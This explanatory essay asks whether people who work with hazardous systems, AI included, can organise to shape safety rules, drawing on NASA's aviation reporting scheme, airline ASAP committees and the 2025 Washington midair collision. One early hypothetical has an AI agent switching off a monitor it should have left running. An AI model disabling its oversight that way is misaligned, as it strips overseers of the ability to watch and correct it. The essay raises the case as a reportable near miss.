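# Frontline operators as an organised safety constituency for AI systems

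## What an organised safety constituency of operators is

A frontline operator is someone whose daily work puts them in direct contact with a hazardous system, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a nurse, or an engineer running AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer largely on their own). In aviation and healthcare, operators formed unions and professional associations, reported what went wrong at work, and so helped shape technical safety rules. Such a group is a safety constituency because it has a lasting interest in safer rules and is organised enough to press for them. Whether the people who work with AI could form one is an open question.

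Suppose an air traffic controller gives a pilot a confusing approach instruction, and the pilot descends too early, then notices and levels off. In the United States, the pilot can report this to NASA. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started the scheme in 1975 after a crash the year before exposed poor information sharing, as the pilots' association AOPA recounts in *NASA ASRS Reports*. NASA staff remove the names, pass urgent hazards to the FAA and periodically publish findings for everyone in aviation.

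Suppose an engineer at an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, watches an agent switch off a monitor it should have left running. She can tell her manager, and some laws may let her go to an official. But AI has no neutral body like NASA to take reports from every lab, remove the names, protect the reporter from punishment and tell the rest of the industry what happened. In 2022 the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* proposed a similar system, with a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns and a separate one for users and other people affected by the technology.

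### Near misses and the promises that bring them in

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the early descent. Near misses usually far outnumber accidents, and everyone involved is alive to explain what happened. An accident leaves wreckage and brings investigators, but a near miss can easily go unreported because often only the people who were there know about it, and one of them may have made the mistake.

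Confidential reporting gives those people a reason to speak. The receiver knows who reported but keeps the name from employers and regulators. Fully anonymous reporting would also protect the reporter, but nobody could call to ask exactly what the controller said. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021) describes how NASA protects reporters while still being able to contact them. Each form has a strip with the reporter's contact details, which NASA can use to follow up. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything else in the report that could identify the people involved, a step known as de-identification. NASA (2021) says that company names are removed too, and lists four principles for the scheme: it is voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive.

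Limited immunity is a promise not to penalise a reporter for an honest mistake, within stated limits. The American version has two layers. The FAA will not use the report itself, or anything it derives from the report, to punish anyone. And if the FAA hears about the violation some other way, it can still make a finding against the pilot, but it will impose no fine or licence suspension so long as:

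- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot lacked the competence or qualifications to fly;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the five years before;
- the pilot sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The deadline is well designed because a pilot often has to decide whether to report before finding out if anyone else noticed. The exclusions matter just as much. NASA sends reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

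Under just culture, the broader rule behind such promises, people are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations but not for honest errors. A 2024 article, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, quotes a definition that names "front-line operators" and protects decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". That standard is harder to apply when an AI system is giving advice, because a controller may in good faith follow a bad recommendation or override a good one. The article calls for legal arguments that would stand up in court and protect people who made a reasonable judgement either way, and it suggests testing them on simulated cases. It also quotes the view that responsibility shifts to the employer, since it is hard to blame controllers who never had proper training on the tool. That seems right, though it assumes someone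 knows what proper training would be.

### What operators know

Managers and regulators learn about a system mostly from documents, such as procedures, statistics and accident reports, while operators watch it run. Operators know about the near misses and the workarounds, which are the unofficial steps people take because the official ones are slow or do not suit the work. A nurse might mute an alarm that goes off all day for no reason. An engineer might give an agent wider permissions than the policy allows, because otherwise it stops every few minutes to ask for approval.

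Operators also know where actual practice differs from the written procedure. Air traffic control, for instance, has "golden rules" about how far apart aircraft must stay, such as five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But controllers may on rare occasions need to be slightly flexible about them, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, so the designer of an AI assistant has to decide whether to make the rules absolute. A controller would know that this decision has to be made, but a designer working only from the rulebook would not.

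This knowledge does not reach decision-makers automatically. A warning can fail to get through even inside a cockpit, so it can certainly fail to get from a hospital ward to a ministry. In 1978 the crew of a flight from Denver failed to make the captain understand that fuel was running low, and the plane ran out and crashed in a suburb of Portland, killing ten people. The World Economic Forum article explains that airlines at the time had no established way to ensure the whole crew was heard in an emergency. The crash helped inspire the teamwork training that flight crews now take.

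Operators also miss things. A pilot sees only what happens in one cockpit and cannot tell whether a confusing instruction was a fluke or happens every week at that airport. Collecting pilots' reports centrally can show which it is. The reports will still omit harms that no operator witnessed, such as those that build up slowly or affect people far away, and this is probably a bigger gap for AI than for aircraft.

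### Why organisation matters

The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on exit, voice and loyalty. People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice), through anything from faint grumbling to violent protest. Loyalty is an attachment that makes them less likely to leave and more likely to speak up. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a summary of the book, highlights two of its arguments. The first is that easy exit weakens voice, because people who can simply leave never learn to complain well. The second is that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, though they would have complained most effectively. The Nigerian railways lost their best critics this way when the customers most likely to make a fuss switched early to lorries.

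An engineer with serious safety worries and several job offers is in much the same position as those customers. If she leaves, the lab loses the person most likely to object next time. Pilots at the big American airlines have more reason to stay and argue, because their pay and schedules depend on seniority and a pilot who changes airline generally starts again at the bottom.

The comparison needs some care, because Hirschman wrote about customers, members and citizens rather than employees. According to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, Richard Freeman and James Medoff were the first to apply his theory to employees, in 1984, when others had already been writing about employee voice for a century. People can also have a voice without anyone acting on what they say. Hirschman warned that managers may welcome complaints as a safety valve. His example was a doubter in President Johnson's administration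 who became its official devil's advocate. Colleagues heard him out from time to time and could then discount what he said. Managers can use a reporting form in the same way, to hear operators' concerns and then discount them.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson dealt with a different part of the problem, namely which groups get the rules they want. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book Wilson edited, describes how he sorted regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on identifiable groups or spread across the population.

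| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread widely** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **Costs concentrated** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

Safety rules tend to fall under entrepreneurial politics. An airline or a lab pays for the rule, and the benefit goes to passengers or the public, most of whom will never hear of it. Such rules can pass, especially after a disaster, but the companies stay involved after public attention fades.

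The four cells alone do not explain that staying power. *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley, 2015) explains it with public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. Members of a small group each have a lot at stake, so they can more easily act together. Wealthy groups can afford more influence. Groups that deal with the same officials year after year also build up knowledge and contacts, and can accept a loss now for a gain later.

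A pilots' union has several of these advantages. Its members get a concentrated benefit from a safer cockpit because they work in it, and the union will still be around in ten years. When both sides are organised, entrepreneurial politics becomes interest group politics. Wansley recommends something close to this as a deliberate strategy. In his example, a legislature that cannot pass a carbon tax can subsidise clean-energy firms, which may later grow strong enough to lobby for the tax themselves. He is writing about firms, insurers and lawyers, not workers, so applying his argument to operators is an inference. Operators also have a different motive from Wansley's groups, since they want pay and secure jobs rather than profit. A rule that requires more staff may serve both safety and jobs, so somebody has to check whether the safety argument would hold if the rule did nothing for jobs.

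Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, asked what happens to Wilson's scheme when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, as is the case for much of AI. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a teaching text on political analysis, objects that politics itself shapes who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, so it classifies each side by whether it has organised. To count as organised, a group must understand its interests, turn them into a practical programme, act together, and be able to reward or punish politicians. The National Rifle Association meets this test. The Occupy movement of 2011 had passionate members but never settled on a programme, and according to the chapter it left no trace on policy. By that standard, several hundred engineers who sign an open letter are not yet a constituency.

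Organised labour also starts from a small base. The same chapter counts 13,776 organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives. Corporations made up 36 percent of them and unions 1 percent.

### Information and power

Operators influence safety through information and through power. They can report what they see and leave somebody else to decide what to do about it. They can also bargain, lobby, strike or take seats on committees, so that ignoring them has consequences. NASA's scheme relies almost entirely on information. The FAA undertakes to correct defects "as necessary" and decides for itself what is necessary.

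Collective bargaining, in which an employer and a union negotiate binding terms of work, is the most familiar form of power, but American law limits what it covers. Paslaski (2024) explains in *Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech* that employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but can refuse to bargain over most other topics. This suits pilots and nurses fairly well, because many of their safety problems, such as how long a pilot flies without rest, are working conditions. Whether a lab should release a model looks much more like a business decision, and the law does not compel bargaining over decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control". Paslaski thinks the categories could be stretched somewhat, since courts have made employers bargain even over cafeteria prices, and unions can lobby for what they cannot bargain for. Workers can also threaten to leave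 together, as 738 of roughly 770 OpenAI employees did in 2023 to get their chief executive back, though they were not demanding a safety rule.

The law can also give workers committee seats without bargaining. Elaine Bernard, who directed Harvard's Trade Union Program, studied North American laws that require joint health and safety committees of workers and managers, and called them a "giant step" beyond traditional bargaining. There is also an argument for including outsiders in regulation. When regulators and companies cooperate closely, the regulator can end up serving the industry, which is known as capture. The usual remedies, such as rotating staff, make cooperation harder, so in *Tripartism* Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed empowering public interest groups as a third party. An operators' union could fill that role, though it would act partly for its own members.

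Whistleblowing differs from confidential reporting. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger, usually accusing someone, and the law usually offers protection only after retaliation. A confidential reporter describes an event, often her own mistake, and the scheme tries to keep her employer from learning her name. Two FAA inspectors were whistleblowers when they told a congressional committee that the agency had let Southwest Airlines fly planes overdue for safety inspections. One of them said that he had found cracks in a fuselage and that supervisors friendly with the airline had stopped him from grounding the planes. A de-identified report would have done little against supervisors who already knew about the problem. An engineer who misconfigures an AI agent and catches it in time has no wrongdoing to disclose, so whistleblower law offers her little.

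### Four questions for every case

Operators who share the danger have their own reason to care about it, and other people are more inclined to believe them. How much they share depends on the job. A pilot dies in the same crash as the passengers. A nurse can catch an infection from a needle, but if she gives a wrong dose, the patient suffers it. AI lab employees would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but may never feel the everyday harm their product does to a stranger.

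*Can they be replaced?* A strike threat is much stronger when it comes from people with scarce licences and years of training than from people the employer can replace within days. AI complicates this because the system the operators are worried about may be able to do their jobs.

Operators are less likely to report a mistake to someone who can fire or fine them. The FAA had NASA collect aviation safety reports because it expected that a separate receiver would protect identities and so bring in more information.

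A scheme can collect reports for years and change little if nobody has a duty to answer them. It helps to ask who must act on the reports, what they have to do and by when, and what happens if they do nothing.

Three groups might form an organised safety constituency for AI. Professionals who work with AI systems, such as nurses and pilots, see how the systems behave in real use, and many already have unions. Employees of AI labs can see dangerous behaviour before a model's public release, but they depend on the labs for their jobs. Heavy users and people paid to rate AI output come across a huge range of failures, but they mostly do not know one another.

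## The Aviation Safety Reporting System

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash much like one that another airline's pilots had narrowly avoided six weeks earlier. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds. When the plane was 44 miles out, a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend straight to 1,800 feet, the altitude his chart gave for a point much closer to the runway. The plane hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

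The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The captain had noticed a 3,400-foot minimum altitude on the chart but decided it did not apply to his route. The controller expected him to follow the chart. About half an hour earlier, another airline's pilot had received a similar clearance, asked what the minimum was, and landed safely with radar guidance.

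The crew that escaped flew for United Airlines, as NASA recounts in *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). In October they made the same mistake on the same approach but missed the mountain, and they realised how low they had been only when they reviewed the chart after landing. United had started an internal programme that January that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment, so the crew reported the incident. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and concluded that controllers would give the clearance later and watch flights on radar when they had time. It also tested the chart on several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need for a recommendation to the FAA, but warned its crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

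TWA's pilots never saw that notice, because airlines had no established way to share such notices. The FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe flight procedures around airports either, and witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet for fear of punishment. Even so, the US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach", and the NTSB found the agency "not responsive" to these long-standing concerns. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, says in AOPA's *Secret is safe* that United had raised the problem and that the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information". Her account goes further than the NTSB's, in which the airline spoke to the tower and made no recommendation.

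### Why the FAA pays and NASA runs it

The FAA first ran its own reporting scheme, which opened in spring 1975 and, by Connell's account, received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes why pilots stayed away. People who had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also withdrawn the immunity offered under a near-miss scheme about a year after the scheme began in 1968, and so few reports followed that it closed.

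The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and pushed for NASA instead. NASA was a good choice because it could not fine anyone or suspend a licence. Its Ames research centre in California also studied human error in aviation and wanted the data. The FAA had reason to pay for the system because it is responsible for removing hazards, and the reports would help it find them. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975. NASA started taking reports on 15 April 1976, and the volume rose roughly tenfold.

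Before recommending the scheme to their members, the pilots' and controllers' organisations insisted that NASA delete the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft. The FAA notes that make and model stayed out of the database until 1995, so for almost twenty years nobody could search it for problems with a particular type of aircraft. The organisations also got seats on an advisory committee, which NASA consults before it changes policy. *ASRS*, in which NASA makes the case for its reporting model, attributes much of the scheme's acceptance to the committee's members, who argued for it inside their unions.

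### What happens to a report

One moonless night in the late 1970s, a controller told a pilot approaching Las Vegas that he could descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot grew worried about high ground and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and wrote to NASA. A report like his would now go through these steps:

1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions, and airlines can forward reports from their internal schemes.
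2. At least two analysts read it. They set aside crimes and accidents, which the scheme does not protect, and look for hazards too urgent to wait.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst phones the pilot. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those people.
4. Staff return the contact strip and de-identify the report. The airport may become "ZZZ", which is a running joke among pilots. Nobody can phone the pilot after this, so the questions have to come first.
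5. If the hazard is serious enough, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or to someone else who could fix it.
6. Analysts choose some reports for the public database, about 7 percent of the total according to AOPA. Excerpts also appear in *Callback*, a monthly newsletter.

The Las Vegas report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures there.

The system's alerts deliberately make no recommendations. Charles Billings, one of the scheme's founders, argued that the people who run aviation must decide how to respond to what it reveals, because any change raises questions of cost and feasibility. A reporting system that took sides on those questions would lose its credibility. This position is reasonable, but it leaves NASA unable to insist on anything.

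### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original immunity was much broader than today's. If anybody reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver. Reports would stay confidential, but the FAA could punish any violation it heard about from another source.

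According to Eisenbraun, Bond said that immunity had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond said. He also thought there was little to lose, since his regional directors all told him that the scheme had taught them nothing significant.

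Pilots' organisations fought the plan in public and in Congress. ALPA's president, John O'Donnell, warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail if the FAA could then build a case against him. Eisenbraun points out that O'Donnell had misunderstood, because the FAA would still never see the reports. His mistake somewhat strengthened his argument, though, because if the head of a union with 30,000 members could misread the protection, ordinary pilots probably would too. The controllers' union, PATCO, objected that its members would hesitate to report anything that might get a colleague or a pilot punished. John Winant, who led the business aviation association and chaired the scheme's advisory committee, said that the FAA, which had to ask NASA whether a report existed before it could act, had made about 3,300 such queries and found a report in only 175 cases. The waiver did not apply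 in 21 of those.

John Burton, chairman of the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, sided with the organisations. He calculated that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within the 45 days allowed, and he attributed another 40 percent to faults in the agency's own equipment or procedures. After one hearing, he called Bond back for a second, asked for better evidence, and warned that Bond had probably broken the law by skipping public consultation. Bond then agreed to settle new terms with the advisory committee, and the second hearing never took place.

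The compromise kept immunity for the person who filed a report and ended it for everyone else. The FAA could now finish its investigation and record a violation even when it could not impose a penalty. People who filed had to prove that they had done so within ten days, and those with an earlier violation since the scheme began lost protection. The ban on using the reports themselves for enforcement also became a formal regulation.

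The FAA's current terms, from 2021, keep most of this, but an earlier violation now counts against a reporter for only five years. The terms don't cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme.

Bond had a point about abuse, since AOPA's own lawyer had described filing as a way to take the "punitive aspect" out of an FAA overreaction. But the organisations had leverage because the scheme was voluntary and their members could stop reporting. Reports kept rising, from over 5,000 a year before the dispute to about 32,000 by the time Corrie published *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). This counts against the gloomier predictions about the compromise, though it does not show what would have happened under Bond's original plan. The new rule may have added to the growth, since each person involved in an incident now had to file separately to get protection.

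### Who reports, and what changed as a result

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, slightly fewer than usual. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, general aviation pilots (mostly private and business flyers) sent 1,418, and flight attendants sent 1,302. Controllers, who used to send nearly half of all reports, sent 266, and mechanics sent 260.

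| Share of reports | 1976–79 | March 1996 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 47.5% | 95% | 69% |
| Controllers | 44.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Others or unidentified | 8% | 1% | 28% |

The drop among controllers fits PATCO's warning, but the cause is hard to establish. The government dismissed most of the country's controllers after a strike in 1981, and today's controllers can report through their own programme instead.

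Some fixes are easy to trace to reports. After a case in Tucson much like the one in Las Vegas, the FAA changed its practice there too. An alert in 1979 led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet. More recently, pilots complained of blinding light from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. NASA issued an alert, the state's energy commission learned of the problem, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors. AOPA also partly credits ASRS with fixing the problem that killed the passengers of Flight 514. Controllers may now tell pilots to maintain a stated altitude before saying "cleared for the approach".

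NASA also claims a part in bigger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. Those claims are harder to assess because other people were pressing for the same changes. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It does not state in its anniversary account how many led to a change, though it admits there that nobody can count the accidents that never happened.

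The reports also cannot show how often a hazard occurs. Their number depends on both how many events happen and what share people report, and nobody knows that share. If reports of close calls at an airport double, close calls may have become twice as common, or a union official may have reminded everyone to file. The FAA adds that most reports are unverified and advises against using them to work out distributions or trends, even though the founders hoped to use them to spot trends. A credible report can still establish that a hazard exists, but measuring how often it occurs requires other data.

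### The Washington collision of 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet circling to land on runway 33 at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was using Route 4, a charted path along the river. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at the route's maximum height over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach to that runway.

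Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport for decades. Investigators found:

- 85 reports that airline pilots made through their companies' programmes between February 2020 and October 2024;
- 26 voluntary reports from controllers between January 2011 and August 2023;
- 90 mandatory reports from controllers between March 2013 and March 2024;
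- 33 ASRS reports between 1988 and 2024.

Some of these may describe the same events. The latest ASRS report, from April 2024, came from a captain whose collision alarm went off while approaching a different runway at the airport. A helicopter was about 300 feet below, and the controller had not mentioned it. The captain asked for better separation from the helicopters that fly up and down the river.

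Radar records gave a much better idea of the scale. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Many of these encounters may have been routine, with one pilot keeping the other aircraft in sight. But in 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

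The pattern was harder to see at the time because the 85 pilot reports were among 16,116 about the airport. One common measure was also reassuring, since alarms instructing pilots to climb or descend sounded less often per flight near National than across the country. But the alarm system suppresses those instructions below 900 feet on descent, so they could not have warned of a conflict on the last stretch before runway 33.

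Controllers in the tower had seen the danger before the collision. The Air Current reports that in May 2013 one of them accidentally turned a helicopter the wrong way, and a regional jet had to abandon its landing to avoid it. Controllers then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport and repeated the proposal in later years. Members told the NTSB that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt it. The group also wanted to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and the tower had identified one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for ground traffic and did not fit the chart's specification.

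The group was informal, so nobody had to give it a proper answer. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce any record of one for Washington. FAA software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who checked them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none as a near midair collision.

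Information also failed to reach the people flying. Helicopter operators mostly did not know they had been setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The Army took no part in the national data-sharing programme, and its own system held no near-miss reports from the area.

The unions did not catch the problem either. ALPA and the controllers' present union, NATCA, both had seats on committees that reviewed pilots' and controllers' reports, and both told the NTSB that they had not seen a raised risk of collision at the airport in the data. Controllers in one tower understood the hazard well enough to propose a fix, but their national union did not identify it from the reports. This counts against the hope that organised operators will notice what a regulator misses.

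Fear of retaliation explains little of this. The tower's controllers said they were comfortable filing reports and raising concerns with their managers. Some FAA air traffic staff did worry about retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. The NTSB listed the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk of a midair collision" among the causes of the crash.

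It has since asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved in one. On 14 March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, six weeks after the collision and nearly twelve years after the near miss that first led controllers to ask for the removal.

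## Airline reporting programmes in which the union has a seat

The controllers who wanted the Washington helicopter route moved had only an informal working group, which the FAA could ignore. Airline pilots have a formal role through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A representative of their union, a manager from the airline and an inspector from the FAA sit on a committee and decide together what to do about each safety report a pilot files.

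American Airlines started the first programme in 1994, according to *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program* (Levin, 2008). By January 2009, 73 airlines were taking part and had signed 172 agreements with pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers, according to an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009).

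### The agreement and the committee

The airline, the FAA and the union, where there is one, sign a memorandum of understanding for each group of employees. The current terms come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). This guidance document does not have the force of law, but it is close to binding in practice because the agency rejects any agreement that departs from it. Any party can withdraw at any time, for any reason.

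In 1975 pilots would not send their reports to the FAA, but under ASAP an FAA inspector reads them, sometimes with the names attached. In exchange, pilots get stronger protection. Under NASA's scheme a pilot avoids the penalty but the FAA can still record a violation, whereas the FAA takes no action against someone whose ASAP report the committee accepts. The committee can also follow up with the pilot, for example by interviewing them a month later or arranging extra training, which NASA cannot do once it has removed the names.

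The event review committee, as the FAA calls it, works by consensus. All three members must agree on whether to accept a report and on what should follow from it. They need not all think the decision is the best one, but each must find it acceptable. Each organisation is supposed to let its representative decide independently, and the FAA warns that a programme will "ultimately fail" if this does not happen.

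The union can block a recommendation it dislikes, but it cannot force the FAA to protect a pilot. If the committee members cannot agree about a report that involves an apparent violation, or a pilot's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept it. A 2018 law helps pilots somewhat by presuming that a report is valid unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it.

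### What the committee must turn away

The committee excludes reports that involve:

- crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification;
- reckless conduct, meaning gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it;
- an act that the person knew was against the rules, except in some emergencies;
- events outside the person's job.

It may also exclude someone who repeats a violation it has already dealt with. Reports in the first group lose all protection, so the FAA and the airline can use everything in them. For the others, the inspector passes on only basic facts, such as the date, flight number and apparent violation, and the FAA must find its own evidence.

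Because ASAP excludes intentional acts, it protects a pilot who forgets a step in a procedure but not one who skips the step on purpose because it never works properly. It is therefore probably better at collecting reports of mistakes than of workarounds, though a workaround may reveal more about what is wrong with the procedure.

A fatal accident in El Paso, Texas, on 16 January 2006 tested these limits. A contract mechanic died while looking for an oil leak in an engine that two pilots were running. The pilots filed a report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it because it saw no intentional disregard for safety. An FAA inspector who thought the pilots had been reckless complained to the Office of Inspector General, which found that the FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the pilots' airline. He had also passed the confidential complaint to the airline and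 the union.

The auditors wanted the programme to exclude accidents, as NASA's does, since investigators look into those anyway. The FAA refused, arguing that employees might be more candid with a committee they trusted. Its 2020 list of exclusions still does not include accidents. The FAA's argument was reasonable, but it depends on the inspector being impartial, which there was good reason to doubt in this case. The pilots had a union representative on the committee. An airline's programme today covers contract workers like the mechanic only if the contract with their employer provides for it.

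### One report from start to finish

Suppose a controller clears a flight to climb to 11,000 feet just as the crew are changing radio frequency. The first officer sets 12,000 feet in the autopilot by mistake. The captain notices at 11,400, they descend to 11,000, and the controller never mentions it.

The captain files a report that evening. The airline's ASAP manager logs it and sends it to the committee, which can invite the first officer to file one too. If he refuses, the committee will refer his part in the event to the FAA for investigation.

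As far as anyone knows, the captain's report is the only evidence that the plane went too high. The FAA calls this a sole-source report, and it would not matter if he had taken two weeks to send it. The airline cannot use it to discipline him. If the controller had also reported the deviation, the FAA could investigate on that evidence, but it would still take no action against the captain once the committee had accepted his report. The airline, however, may discipline a pilot for anything it learns independently of his report.

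The committee interviews both pilots and finds that a new checklist puts the altitude check at the moment when crews usually change frequency. It agrees on a training session for the pilots and recommends moving the check. Once they finish the session, the committee closes the report, and the airline should keep the matter out of their training records and personnel files. A pilot who refuses the training loses his protection.

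The airline has more freedom, because the head of the relevant department can adopt the new checklist, modify it or decline it. If they decline, the ASAP manager records the reason in a database and should raise the problem with senior managers and the FAA. The committee reviews the database once a year to check whether its fixes worked and whether later changes to a manual have undone them. This leaves a much better record than the Washington controllers had, because a refusal comes with a reason, but the airline can still refuse.

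In 2009 the records often lacked detail. The Office of Inspector General found that one airline had received 310 reports in a quarter and listed three safety improvements, with nothing about what the other reports contained. At another, missed checklist items were the most serious problem in early 2006 and were still appearing two quarters later. The auditors took such repetition as a sign that a programme was not working, which is a bit harsh, since pilots will always miss some checklist items and a good programme will keep receiving reports of it. But the FAA's inspectors copied the repeated problems into their reports to headquarters without asking whether the airline's remedies had worked.

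The FAA also could not look for patterns across airlines, because the reports stayed on the airlines' own computers. Thirteen big airlines had joined a data-sharing system, but an executive board had to approve each query and the results were not public. Even the auditors could not get the airlines' records. Pilots were willing to report because their reports were confidential, but this also made it hard for outsiders to check what the reports achieved.

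### The gatekeeper for flight data

A committee can only discuss what somebody has reported, but airlines also collect data from recorders on their aircraft. Software picks out flights that went outside set limits, for instance by descending too fast near the ground. In the example above, the recorder would have shown the extra 400 feet even if neither pilot had reported it.

Pilots had reason to worry that an airline could use flight data to watch every one of them on every flight. American programmes therefore remove the crew's identity from the data and let only one person, the gatekeeper, restore it. The gatekeeper is normally a pilot from the union. When analysts see something they cannot explain, the gatekeeper looks up the crew, phones them and passes on their explanation without their names. A 2001 federal regulation also bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme against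 the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts.

Under this arrangement, the airline knows what happened on a flight, but only the union knows who was flying. Recorded data can also show how often something happens, but the reason comes from the phone call.

### Four airlines lose their programmes

Delta's pilots lost their ASAP in late 2006. Their union, ALPA, objected that the airline was imposing extra measures, such as check rides (in which an examiner tests a pilot's flying), on pilots who had filed reports. Delta's managers told the Office of Inspector General that the union wanted the airline to leave those pilots alone and thought it wrong even to interview them. ALPA's explanation was that many pilots saw any corrective action, including time in a simulator, as punishment.

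American Airlines wanted to remain free to discipline a pilot if it had learned of an event from a source outside the programme, and the Allied Pilots Association wanted the agreement to restrict that. In April 2008 the two sides extended the old agreement while they kept talking, according to ISHN's *Pilots, Airline Extend Safety Program*. The talks failed and the programme stopped in October. The union accused American of using the programme to discipline pilots for inadvertent lapses, according to eTurboNews's *Can Obama make airlines unions get along*, and the union's safety chief blamed a lack of trust. American's flight safety manager said the company wanted to renew.

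Comair's programme also stopped in October 2008, and pilots at US Airways dropped out after American's did. The disputes arose during hostile labour relations, and safety experts were exasperated. "Safety systems do not belong on the bargaining table," Bill Voss, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Levin, adding that he couldn't care less about either side's story.

A promise not to punish people who report is a promise about discipline, so somebody has to negotiate its terms. The unions' power to leave the programmes also makes the promise credible. Using that power can have serious consequences, as at Delta, where pilots had no programme for about two years, although they could still report to NASA.

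Delta, ALPA and the FAA announced a new agreement on 28 January 2009, after the FAA had urged the airline and the union to settle. Delta Air Lines' *Delta Reinstates Pilot Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) describes the new terms as mirroring those already in place for pilots at Northwest Airlines, with which Delta had merged. American and its pilots restored their programme on 27 March, and in the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) Voss called it "the last big program" to return. US Airways had also signed again by the time the auditors published their findings in May, and Comair later reinstated its programme, as BizJournals reported in *Comair Reinstates Safety Program*.

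The FAA's 2020 terms include something each side wanted. Committees may interview pilots and require training, much as Delta had wanted, and airlines may act on information they obtain independently, as American had insisted. Pilots have the rule about personnel files, and the FAA stopped sending warning letters over accepted reports in October 2015.

### The controllers' version

Air traffic controllers got a similar programme in 2008, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. Each committee has one member from the controllers' union, NATCA, one from FAA air traffic management and one from the separate FAA office that oversees air traffic control. The FAA holds two of the three seats because it both employs and regulates the controllers.

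According to NTSB figures, controllers around Washington filed voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters much less often than airline pilots did. But controllers must already report some events, so many may have seen little reason to file a second, voluntary report. The low count is therefore weak evidence that they were afraid to speak up.

### Boeing and its engineers

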